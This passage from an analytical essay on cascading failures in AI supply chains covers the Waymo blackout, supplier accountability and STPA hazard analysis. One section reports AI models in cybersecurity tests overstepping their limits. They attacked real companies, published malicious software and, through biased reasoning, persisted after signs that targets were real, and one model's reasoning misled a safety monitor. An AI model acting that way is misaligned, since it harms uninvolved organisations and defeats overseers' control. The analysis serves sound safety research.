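The second incident involves people and streets as well as software. Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, and on 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. The filing that Waymo (2026) sent to the state regulator, together with the city's own account, gives this sequence:

1. Traffic signals started to go dark at around midday.
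2. Waymo's vehicles treated them as four-way stops, as their designers intended. In some cases a vehicle asked a remote worker to confirm that it could cross, and waited for the answer.
3. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed down.
4. Some vehicles stayed where they were at dark intersections and added to the congestion.
5. Stationary vehicles blocked buses and emergency crews. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent a long time on hold.
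6. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its ride service. The city received most of its reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to say how many vehicles had stopped, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that 829 vehicles had been in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority both incorrectly describe these stops as more than 1,500 stalled vehicles. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as traffic, and the vehicle drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops.

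The consequences were still serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports that a disabled Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes. The agencies found 42 separate reports of incidents with driverless vehicles, compared with six the previous Saturday. They caution that their records cannot fully separate the effect of the vehicles from that of the power cut, and that many incidents probably went unrecorded.

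Most of the parts had a record of working. Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reported that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the confirmation procedure had been effective in smaller outages. According to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, Waymo announced in November that its remote assistance programme had passed a review against industry best practice by TÜV SÜD, an outside inspection firm.

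The effects of an outage can grow faster than its size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. When vehicles send 18 a minute, few of them wait long. When they send 25, the backlog grows by five a minute, even though the vehicles themselves haven't changed and the staff are working as well as before. After half an hour, 150 vehicles are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes.

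The calculation about rare sessions would have been unreliable here because it treats sessions as independent, while these vehicles all depended on the same group of remote workers. A tester who sent one vehicle through 10,000 dark intersections, with a remote worker always free to answer, would have found almost nothing wrong.

No one could tell from the blocked streets alone what to repair, and people who knew the field gave different explanations. KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, which suggests a shortage of staff, although the number on duty during the blackout may have differed. In an early statement reproduced by LightSource, Waymo also blamed some of the delays on poor local connectivity, which more staff would not have fixed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars'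 software did not seem to have failed and that the company had an "operational management failure".

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith focused on what a vehicle does while it waits. He has long argued that the industry needs a minimum standard for the safe state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue, and he saw the jams as a reason for one. Waymo's rule for ending service may also have mattered. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's representatives told the city they had not paused the service immediately because their protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. The rule was sensible for riders, but it kept vehicles on the road.

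Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that vehicles there ask for confirmation less often. A sudden rise in requests also sets off an alert. These changes should shorten the queue, but asking less often removes some human checks that Waymo had introduced out of caution. The company would need to test whether vehicles cross dark intersections as safely without them.

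Later official findings do not settle the cause. In May 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August it approved an expansion of the service. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) makes no finding about why the vehicles stopped. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in a protest, but the commission's staff replied that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles.

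A load test might have exposed the problem. Waymo could have simulated its full San Francisco fleet on a busy Saturday evening, with a realistic number of remote workers answering requests, and switched off more and more traffic signals until the waiting time became unacceptable. Adding calls from emergency dispatchers would have shown whether the hotline could cope too. Waymo later told the city that the surge in requests from vehicles had also delayed answers on the hotline.

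Some of this is hindsight. Nobody outside Waymo knew beforehand that confirmations would be the bottleneck, and a careful planner might have focused on mobile networks or vehicle depots instead. But large power cuts are foreseeable in a city that has been preparing for a major earthquake for years. Dispatchers had also called the hotline five times on 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, and spent a total of 38 minutes on those calls without getting an effective response. That would have been a reason to test the hotline under pressure, though it did not point to a problem with dark traffic signals.

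### Whether better end-to-end tests would be enough

A defender of end-to-end testing could argue that the tests proposed for both incidents are end-to-end tests. This is true of the sycophancy test, which needs only conversations and final replies, so OpenAI could have caught the problem without examining how its reward signals affected one another. The update is good evidence that a company can run many tests of a finished product and leave out an important one, but it doesn't show that the missing test had to examine the system's internal workings.

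The Waymo case gives less support to testing only the finished product. A load test is end-to-end only if the "finished product" includes the remote workers, the hotline and enough vehicles to overload both. To design such a test, someone first has to notice that every vehicle depends on the same staff and ask what would make all the vehicles call at once. That person is already analysing the cascade, even if the test then measures only how long the streets stay blocked.

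The fourth premise is therefore stronger as a claim about how evaluators find the right test than about what an end-to-end test could detect. In the furniture retailer's case, a tester who samples sessions at random needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of encountering the dangerous combination at least once. If she already suspects that old disputes, changed policies and foreign languages might interact, she can set up all three in a single session and repeat it a hundred times. To choose which combinations to suspect, testers need a separate method and knowledge of components that their organisation may not run.

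## Why no organisation sees or controls the whole chain

Neumann and Singh's fifth premise is that no party normally sees the whole chain. If so, there may be nobody who could suspect a bad combination. Because this premise is about organisations, experiments on models can't settle it. The most detailed evidence comes from security tests in 2026, in which AI models from four developers broke into the systems of real companies. All four developers had used the same supplier.

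### The accountability horizon

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see along its supply chain. The furniture retailer, for example, has a contract with the firm that provides its search software. It may know which cloud company that firm uses, but probably not whose data the firm used to train its ranking model. Visibility is limited in the other direction too, since the developer of the foundation model doesn't know the retailer's returns policy.

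People can also examine far less of the chain than they are able to see. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many did not think it was within their power, or part of their job, to answer the questions about harm in guidelines for responsible AI. Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to the way engineers assemble software from ready-made modules that pass between many people.

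An engineer who builds a general search tool can't know whether customers will use it to search for furniture or medical records. A hospital's engineer may assume that the toolmaker has already checked it, so neither of them examines the tool in the hospital. The interviews show how engineers think about their responsibilities, but not how often harm results.

### Hidden interactions and dispersed control

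Hopkins and colleagues, who studied how explanations degrade between companies, also describe AI supply chains as graphs. Each node is a model or dataset, and an arrow runs from each component to whatever someone builds from it. A small version of the retailer's chain has four nodes:

- D, a collection of customer conversations sold by a data company
- M, a chatbot model that one supplier trained on D
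- F, a filter that another supplier trained on D
- C, the retailer's chatbot, which combines M and F

The arrows are D → M, D → F, M → C and F → C. The retailer knows about M and F because it bought them, but it doesn't know about D. Suppose D labels a certain kind of refund scam as an ordinary request. M may then go along with the scam, and F may let the reply through. The retailer chose two suppliers so that one would catch the other's mistakes, but it has less protection than it thinks.

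Hopkins and colleagues call this a hidden interaction. An organisation that knows its chain only up to m steps upstream cannot see interactions among components further away. For the retailer, m is 1. If m were 2, the retailer would see D and both of its arrows. In the paper's example, a company further trains a model without knowing that its data overlaps with the data the developer used, which can make the resulting model overconfident on the overlap.

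The facts needed to spot the retailer's problem are spread across several organisations. Each supplier knows that it used D, and the data company knows that it sold D to both. But none of them necessarily knows that the retailer has combined M and F. The retailer could find out that both suppliers used D if it thought to ask them what they trained on and they answered.

An organisation can see a component without controlling it. Hopkins and colleagues call control dispersed when someone upstream can make a change that the downstream organisation can't reverse by adjusting its own component. If M's developer makes the model's replies more formal, the retailer can probably correct this with a line in the system prompt. But if the developer replaces M with a version that can't read photographs, customers can no longer send pictures of damaged sofas, and the retailer can't fix this with a system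 prompt. It would have to persuade the developer to restore the ability or find another supplier.

Taken literally, the definition covers almost every model update, because its test is whether the downstream organisation can reproduce the old behaviour exactly. Evaluators mostly need to know whether the retailer can restore just the behaviour that its safety depended on.

Hopkins and colleagues argue that a company that controls every component can deal with such problems internally. That control makes repairs easier but doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the problem in time. Waymo ran its vehicles, remote staff and emergency hotline itself, and they still failed together during the San Francisco power cut.

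### Who can put a harm right

When something goes wrong, the person harmed needs to find someone who can act. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses. The table applies them to the employee whose remark about feeling overwhelmed led to a formal mental health report.

| Response | Meaning | In the employee's case |
|---|---|---|
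| Recourse | Someone stops the harm | The employer halts further escalations |
| Repair | Someone corrects the harm | The employer withdraws the report |
| Reparation | Someone compensates for the harm | The employer or the vendor pays damages |
| Prevention | Someone reduces the harm before it occurs | The vendor tests its service with realistic message histories |

The employer can provide recourse and withdraw this report, but only the vendor can change how its service recognises a crisis. The employee may not know that the vendor exists. She could stop using the chatbot, which is also a form of recourse, but the report would stay on file.

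The paper argues that who holds power in a market affects which of these responses people can get. A large business customer may be able to pressure a model provider, while an individual user often knows little about what happens upstream. Businesses can also become locked in to a model, because an application built around its quirks is expensive to move to another. As a result, whoever notices a harm first may be the least able to get it fixed.

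This analysis is conceptual, so it identifies obstacles to redress but does not measure how often people meet them. According to the analysis, these obstacles are not inherent in complicated systems, because people design AI supply chains and could assign responsibilities in them differently.

### Security tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, developers often test whether it can carry out cyberattacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into an invented company's simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. As in many other safety tests, the safeguards that the released model will have are usually off, so the sealed environment is the main thing keeping the test harmless.

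Irregular, a security testing company, built such environments for several leading developers, and some of them were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model gained access to real organisations' systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth. The incidents involved different models:

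- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems in January after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its invented target, in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target and broke into unrelated systems that it took to be part of the exercise.

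Irregular misconfigured the test environments, leaving them connected to the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* accepts that the access was unintentional, but explains that some tests need a controlled connection because real attackers use the internet. Irregular had also checked the invented company's name but missed a little-known real domain.

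Anthropic's prompt wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This would have been true in a sealed environment, but the prompt described a component that another organisation ran, and nobody had verified the description. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look. Irregular says that the instructions in one scenario named the target's internal addresses, but naming them didn't forbid the model to look elsewhere.

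Anthropic has since asked outside testers to phrase such boundaries as instructions (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If someone has misconfigured the network, the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies.

Anthropic, the developer, had also decided to run the tests without its usual safeguards and relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It later found that the cyber filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first reported. Using those filters would have defeated the purpose of the test, but Anthropic could have taken other precautions, such as checking the network before each run and monitoring the model as it worked.

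Irregular's environment also contributed to the research model's incident by automatically shutting down the target machine after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model then could not complete its task, and it searched for the target elsewhere.

The models' own conduct is harder to separate from these conditions. According to OpenAI (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, began a similar exercise on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. Its prompt specified which networks the models could attack and named several systems that were off limits. The institute still recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models.

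Models therefore overstepped even when the network was not misconfigured and they had been told nothing false about the internet. But the institute had not told them how they were allowed to use their connection, which it considers a possible contributing cause, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the models' conduct.

### Why nobody noticed for months

The institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the exercise began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January, but the company began searching only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate breakout by its own models. Anthropic found three incidents within a day, in records it already held.

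According to Irregular, the incidents were hard to detect partly because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Ordinary monitoring tools also flag most of the behaviour recorded in a cyberattack exercise, because it would look alarming anywhere else.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of records that turned out to involve internet access. The company found the January incident in August, while gathering material for an outside investigation. It then scanned about 481 million records, including many from training and other kinds of tests, and found no other case of similar severity.

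This history partly supports the fifth premise. Anthropic missed the problem partly because it didn't know about the network setting, which was on Irregular's side. But it also hadn't looked closely at its own records, which contained the evidence that models had reached the internet. Anthropic admits that it generally reviewed only a sample of these records after the fact.

The affected companies were in a worse position. The two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not seek any of the four kinds of redress until somebody told them.

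The companies then shared information with each other faster than with the public. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told the relevant developers by the end of July and later confirmed that the breaches disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were part of one issue. Google's case became public only in September. Google had decided that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

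The four developers were in much the same position as the retailer with its two suppliers. They shared an upstream component, and one developer's records would not have shown that the others had the same problem.

The published accounts still disagree on basic facts. Constantin dates all the incidents to May, but Anthropic places its earliest ones in January and April. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The number of scenarios matters because disabling one would not fix a problem that affected several.

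### How reruns changed the diagnosis

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and they wrote in their reasoning that they believed it. Anthropic criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, but it was somewhat reassured that its newest model, the research model, had recognised a real company and stopped on its own.

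By the end of August, Anthropic described an operational failure combined with two alignment problems. In September, it called the models' behaviour misaligned and named the two problems: recklessness and biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It also regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

Much of the new evidence came from reruns, in which Anthropic took the record of an incident up to some point, changed something in it and let the model continue from there many times. If a model had attacked real systems only because it mistook them for simulations, clearer signs that they were real should have made it stop more often.

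| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | It acted outside the test in about 45% of reruns, as before |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets just before its next step | It stopped in 90% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of reruns |
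| Research model | None | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns |
| Research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | It never stopped |
| Research model | A thought, inserted into its reasoning, that the target was real | It always stopped |

Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software, the signs of reality raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. A mistaken belief therefore cannot be the whole explanation. It was part of it, because an explicit statement did stop the model from continuing as planned. Even then, in 22% of reruns, the model searched for a simulated way to do the same thing.

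Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the information that the model had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions. It could interpret the evidence correctly, but seems to have interpreted it differently once it was committed to a plan.

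Reruns of the research model undermined one of July's more hopeful findings. The model had stopped in the original run, but it rarely stopped within ten actions when Anthropic replayed the same moment. Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck. The model might still have stopped eventually in most runs if each decision was fairly independent of the last, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the decisions were independent.

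Other reruns suggest that the set-up also contributed. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending a task that had become impossible, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. The September diagnosis therefore keeps the operational causes and adds the models' conduct to them. Sealing the environment would have prevented the harm even with the same model, though a better-behaved model might also have stopped without that fix.

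One model's reasoning also caused a downstream safeguard to fail. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run and looks for reckless behaviour. The monitor would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. This is a small cascade, because the model's bias was passed on to the monitor that should have detected it.

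The reruns are limited evidence. They start partway through a record that may already contain harmful behaviour, and a model may simply continue it. In longer reruns, another Claude model invented the outside systems' responses, and language models classified many of the results. Comparisons between versions of a record are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

For newer models, Anthropic built a full simulation of a misconfigured exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the figures are weak evidence of how they would behave on the real internet.

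### What outsiders have confirmed

Anthropic was investigating its own models, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agreement gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. In a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's view of Anthropic's August risk report, but they worked from that report alone, without the access promised for the investigation.

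Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, reports that someone posting as Boyd had independently identified the software that Mythos 5 published. This confirms that the software reached a public repository, but does not explain why the model put it there. Anthropic has released the record of that run, so other researchers can at least check Anthropic's interpretation of the model's reasoning.

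Irregular's interpretation is closer to Anthropic's July position. It argues that the incident it examined most closely shows nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site had weak security and most leading models could have broken in. This is a good argument about capabilities, but it doesn't explain why a model would continue after recognising that its target was real, as Opus 4.7 did. Constantin likewise argues that a model that attacks aggressively in what it believes is an exercise is doing what it was asked to do. Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 make that defence harder to accept, although they still need independent checking.

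### Would open model weights solve the problem?

Some of these difficulties arise because companies keep their models private. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines. A retailer could then keep using the version it had tested even after the developer released a new one, which would remove one way in which control is dispersed. Outsiders could also rerun incidents and examine the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did, without the developer's permission.

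But a model's weights don't show how it was made. Hopkins and colleagues point out that different combinations of upstream data and training can lead to the same final behaviour, so nobody can work out from the behaviour which combination produced it. In the four-node example, the retailer could have the weights of both M and F and still not know that their suppliers had used D, unless the suppliers also disclosed their training data.

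A model's weights also contain no information about the other components. The workplace mental health chatbot uses an open-weight model, but the employee still can't tell whether her old messages or the vendor's service caused the report. In the security tests, inspecting the weights would not have revealed that Irregular's network was open. Publishing weights can even leave the developer knowing less about how a model is used, because people who run it on their own machines don't have to tell the developer what they do with it.

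### Does a long list of causes let everyone escape blame?

A more uncomfortable objection is that studying cascades gives every company an excuse. Researchers have long warned of a "many hands" problem in computing, where people pass blame along until nobody is held responsible. A report that lists five causes could make this easier, since each party can point to the other four. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular.

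One party's blame doesn't shrink because others are also at fault, so the objection is wrong to treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided among them. A sealed network would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic thinks a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet, and it reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. If any one of these precautions would have been enough, a company that neglected one of them could have prevented the whole harm.

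In this case, a longer list of causes also led to more work for the developer. After the July diagnosis, Anthropic planned better monitoring and closer checks on its suppliers. By September it had also added tests for biased reasoning and recklessness, including an exercise with a misconfigured environment and no permitted solution. It would have had less reason to add these tests if it had still seen the incidents as mainly operational.

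A list of causes doesn't establish who is at fault. The company that shared a name with Irregular's invented target was part of the causal chain, and its weak security made the attack easier, but it had never agreed to take part in a test. Blame depends on what each party controlled, what it knew or could reasonably have found out, and what it had committed to do. If an investigator records only the sequence of effects, these questions remain open, and companies can exploit that.

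Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. This is sensible because it stops each company from waiting for the others to make repairs. But the approach is voluntary and covers only the fixes. Any further claim by the companies whose systems the models entered would depend on legal duties and on what records the parties kept.

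## Finding dangerous combinations before deployment

The dangers a company could reasonably have found before an incident depend partly on the methods available to it. Few companies have the resources to test every combination of components, and random test sessions tend to miss the rare ones. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, helps analysts work out on paper which interactions could be dangerous. Combination testing, from software engineering, covers many combinations of settings with few tests. The two methods work well together because STPA helps testers decide which combinations to try first, and testing can help show whether a danger identified on paper occurs in practice.

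The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards, diagram who controls what and what feedback they receive, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause them. The workplace mental health chatbot is a useful example because it can do harm both by reporting an employee who has only had a bad week and by overlooking one who is in real danger.

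### Losses and hazards

A loss can be anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the chatbot, two matter most:

- L1: An employee suffers because of a needless report about her mental health.
- L2: An employee in crisis comes to harm because nobody helps.

The choice of losses affects the rest of the analysis. An employer worried about lawsuits might list only L2, while employees would probably insist on L1. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and found the traditional list of deaths, injuries and damage too narrow. They added others, such as the loss of patients' privacy and of artists' creativity.

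Next, the analysts name the hazards:

- H1: The company's records describe an employee as in crisis when she is not. (This can lead to L1.)
- H2: An employee is in crisis and nobody who could help knows. (This can lead to L2.)

A hazard has to cause a loss only in the worst surrounding conditions, not every time. H1 does no harm if nobody opens the file, but it could if a manager reads it before deciding on promotions. "The AI service misjudges a message" is one possible cause of a hazard, in one component, so it would not count as a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who start with such causes can easily overlook less obvious ones.

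Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint. The records must not describe a healthy employee as being in crisis, and somebody who can help must know about every real crisis. The company could satisfy the first constraint by never filing a report, and could come close to satisfying the second by reporting everybody, so the analysts have to check any design against both.

### Who controls what

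In STPA, a controller is any person, organisation or program that makes decisions about something else in the system. The controller bases these decisions on a picture of the situation, which feedback should keep accurate. Suppose the company's server files reports automatically and a wellbeing officer reads them.

| Controller | Control actions | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Chooses which messages the database supplies; sets the rule for filing reports | The number of reports |
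| Vendor | Sets the AI service's crisis threshold | Nothing about which results were wrong |
| AI service | Tells the server whether there is a crisis | The new message and the earlier ones |
| Company server | Sends the crisis plan to the model; files a report | The AI service's result |
| Wellbeing officer | Contacts the employee; closes the case | The report and the employee's own account |

Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing such a structure can expose flaws, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs. Here, the vendor sets a threshold without learning how often the service is wrong. Only the officer hears the employee's side, and by then the report is already on file.

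Even if the vendor intends its service only to give advice, the service in effect decides who gets reported if the server acts on every positive result. Rismani and colleagues found the same problem in a system that warns doctors about possible sepsis in premature babies. The system supports the doctor's decision if she can ignore the warning, but becomes a controller if the hospital requires her to act on it. They recommend drawing control relationships for a particular context, since the same software can have different roles in two hospitals.

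### Unsafe control actions

In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google's reliability engineers list the four ways a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to take a necessary action, take a wrong or inadequate one, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop an action too soon or continue it for too long. The table applies these types to the server's reports. Filing a report takes only a moment, so the last row covers how long the case stays open.

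| Type | How it could lead to a needless report (H1) | How it could lead to a missed crisis (H2) |
|---|---|---|
| Action missing | – | The server files no report on an employee in crisis, and nobody else knows |
| Wrong action | The server reports an employee who is not in crisis | The server files so many reports that the officer overlooks an urgent one |
| Wrong time or order | The server files the report before anyone has spoken to the employee | The server files Friday night's report on Monday morning |
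| Wrong duration | The case stays open after the officer has found no crisis | The case closes after one reassuring message |

The "wrong action" row shows that the same fault can cause both losses. A server that reports too readily harms the employees it reports and can also hide the one who needs help. The control structure above has eight control actions, so a full analysis would need 32 such checks. Some would find no problem, but others would cover actions a tester might never consider, such as the vendor changing its threshold without telling the employer.

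### Scenarios and repairs

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about. Google's engineers look for causes in four places: the controller's own behaviour, the feedback it receives, the route by which its action reaches the thing it controls, and the behaviour of that thing. For the needless report, this could give:

- **Controller:** The server's rule is to file a report after any positive result, however uncertain.
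- **Feedback:** The database supplies three months of messages without dates, and the AI service treats old stress as new.
- **Route:** The officer withdraws the report, but the withdrawal never reaches a copy in the personnel system.
- **Controlled process:** The records system receives the withdrawal but keeps the crisis label on the employee's file.

In one scenario for the missed crisis, the AI service takes too long to answer. The server has to reply to the employee within a few seconds, so it treats the missing answer as "no crisis", and the employee receives a friendly message about time management. The service may have met its contract, which allows occasional delays, and the server may have followed its instructions exactly.

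Google had a similar problem in 2021 with a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service uses less than its share. The program worked as designed, but it received usage figures that were far too low for an important service and scheduled a drastic cut. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect. Google's engineers write that they often understand the feedback in their systems less well than the commands. Because their example explains a known incident, hindsight may have made the right scenario easier to find.

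A scenario can lead directly to a requirement, such as "the server must not treat a missing answer as a negative result". It also suggests a test in which the company disconnects the AI service, sends a worrying message and checks whether anyone receives an alert. This is a form of error injection in which the answer is missing rather than wrong.

Repairs need the same analysis as the original design. If an officer had to approve every report, there would be fewer needless ones, but a crisis on Friday night might wait until Monday. In the current control structure, the server both sends the crisis plan and files a report after a positive result. Separating these actions seems better, because they would not need to share a threshold. The company could offer help at a low threshold and file a report only after somebody has spoken to the employee, though it would still need a way to reach someone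 who ignores the offer.

### Failure mode analysis and fault trees

Engineers had other ways of looking for danger long before STPA. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts work out how each part or step of a process could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. They then multiply the three scores and usually deal with the failures with the highest results first.

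Suppose analysts give a needless report scores of 6, 5 and 7, and a missed crisis 10, 2 and 8. Multiplying the scores gives 210 and 160, so the needless report ranks first even though the missed crisis could be fatal. STPA produces no comparable score, and analysts can rank its results only by the losses involved. That avoids false precision, but it leaves a company with a long list and less guidance on where to start.

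A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could produce it. It uses "and" to join causes that must occur together and "or" to join alternatives. If the AI service wrongly flags 2% of conversations and an officer who checks each case overlooks half of the mistakes, the tree gives a 1% rate of needless reports, provided the errors are independent.

Leveson and Thomas object that these methods treat accidents as the result of failures and assume that parts behave the same in isolation as they do together. They also argue that the probabilities used in these methods require failures to be random, which software and human failures are not. This second objection is weaker for language models because testers can measure their error rates, although those rates may change when another component alters the input.

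One of their examples comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. On the ferries, the cars moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them all, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. An FMEA of the device would look for ways it could fail to stop a thief or disable the car for no reason, so it would miss this problem unless the analyst thought of cars being carried by ferry.

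A presentation from INCOSE, a systems engineering association, separates unreliable behaviour from unsafe behaviour. It associates FMEA with scenarios that are unreliable but not unsafe, and fault trees with scenarios that are both unreliable and unsafe. STPA also covers scenarios in which the system is unsafe although every part is reliable. In the presentation's example, sensors on the legs of the Mars Polar Lander gave false signals as the legs unfolded. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

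Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set aside FMEA and fault trees for similar reasons in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, their study of AI coding agents used inside an AI developer. They add that a fault tree assumes a clear triggering event, but people could lose control of such agents gradually without one.

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) directly compared FMEA and STPA by applying both to an image generator at three stages, using interviews with eight developers and evaluators and workshops with 15 artists.

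| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the generator with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Both methods showed that a filter for non-English text might delete new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. STPA also identified possible problems between teams. The ethics team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late, or the product team might never see the results of the output filter. The equal totals mean little, because neither list was exhaustive and their items are not equivalent. But the study does not support the handbook's claim that, in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and many more scenarios, at much lower cost. Leveson and Thomas developed STPA, so they have an interest in its success.

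### Results and costs in AI systems

The most useful results from applying STPA to AI systems concern people as well as software. In the sepsis case, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that a doctor who trusts the model too much or misunderstands a warning could make a wrong diagnosis, even if the model is accurate enough on its own. An audit of the model could miss this hazard. They also identified scenarios that traditional STPA rarely considers, in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what the AI system can do before anyone adapts the safeguards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, likewise concluded that STPA can identify causal factors that unstructured analyses may miss.

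These studies show that analysts can apply STPA to AI and obtain plausible scenarios, but not how many of those scenarios would have happened or how many real ones the analysts missed. Rismani and Shelby's team compared its results with existing literature, but acknowledged that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that haven't occurred.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same documents and therefore to find different hazards. They see this as normal for such methods, which still rely on analysts' judgement but make it open to inspection. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and comparing the hazards they list. This would help, but analysts working from the same incomplete documents would share the same gaps.

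A small analysis takes little time. In the image generator study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying one method to one stage, not counting the interviews and workshops. Google's engineers report that analysing each of the company's most complex systems takes weeks and produces hundreds of scenarios. They fixed problems before they caused outages, but nobody can know how many would have caused one.

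STPA also takes practice. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposed a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because beginners may get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two Google engineers explain that the company is adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software.

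### Automating the analysis

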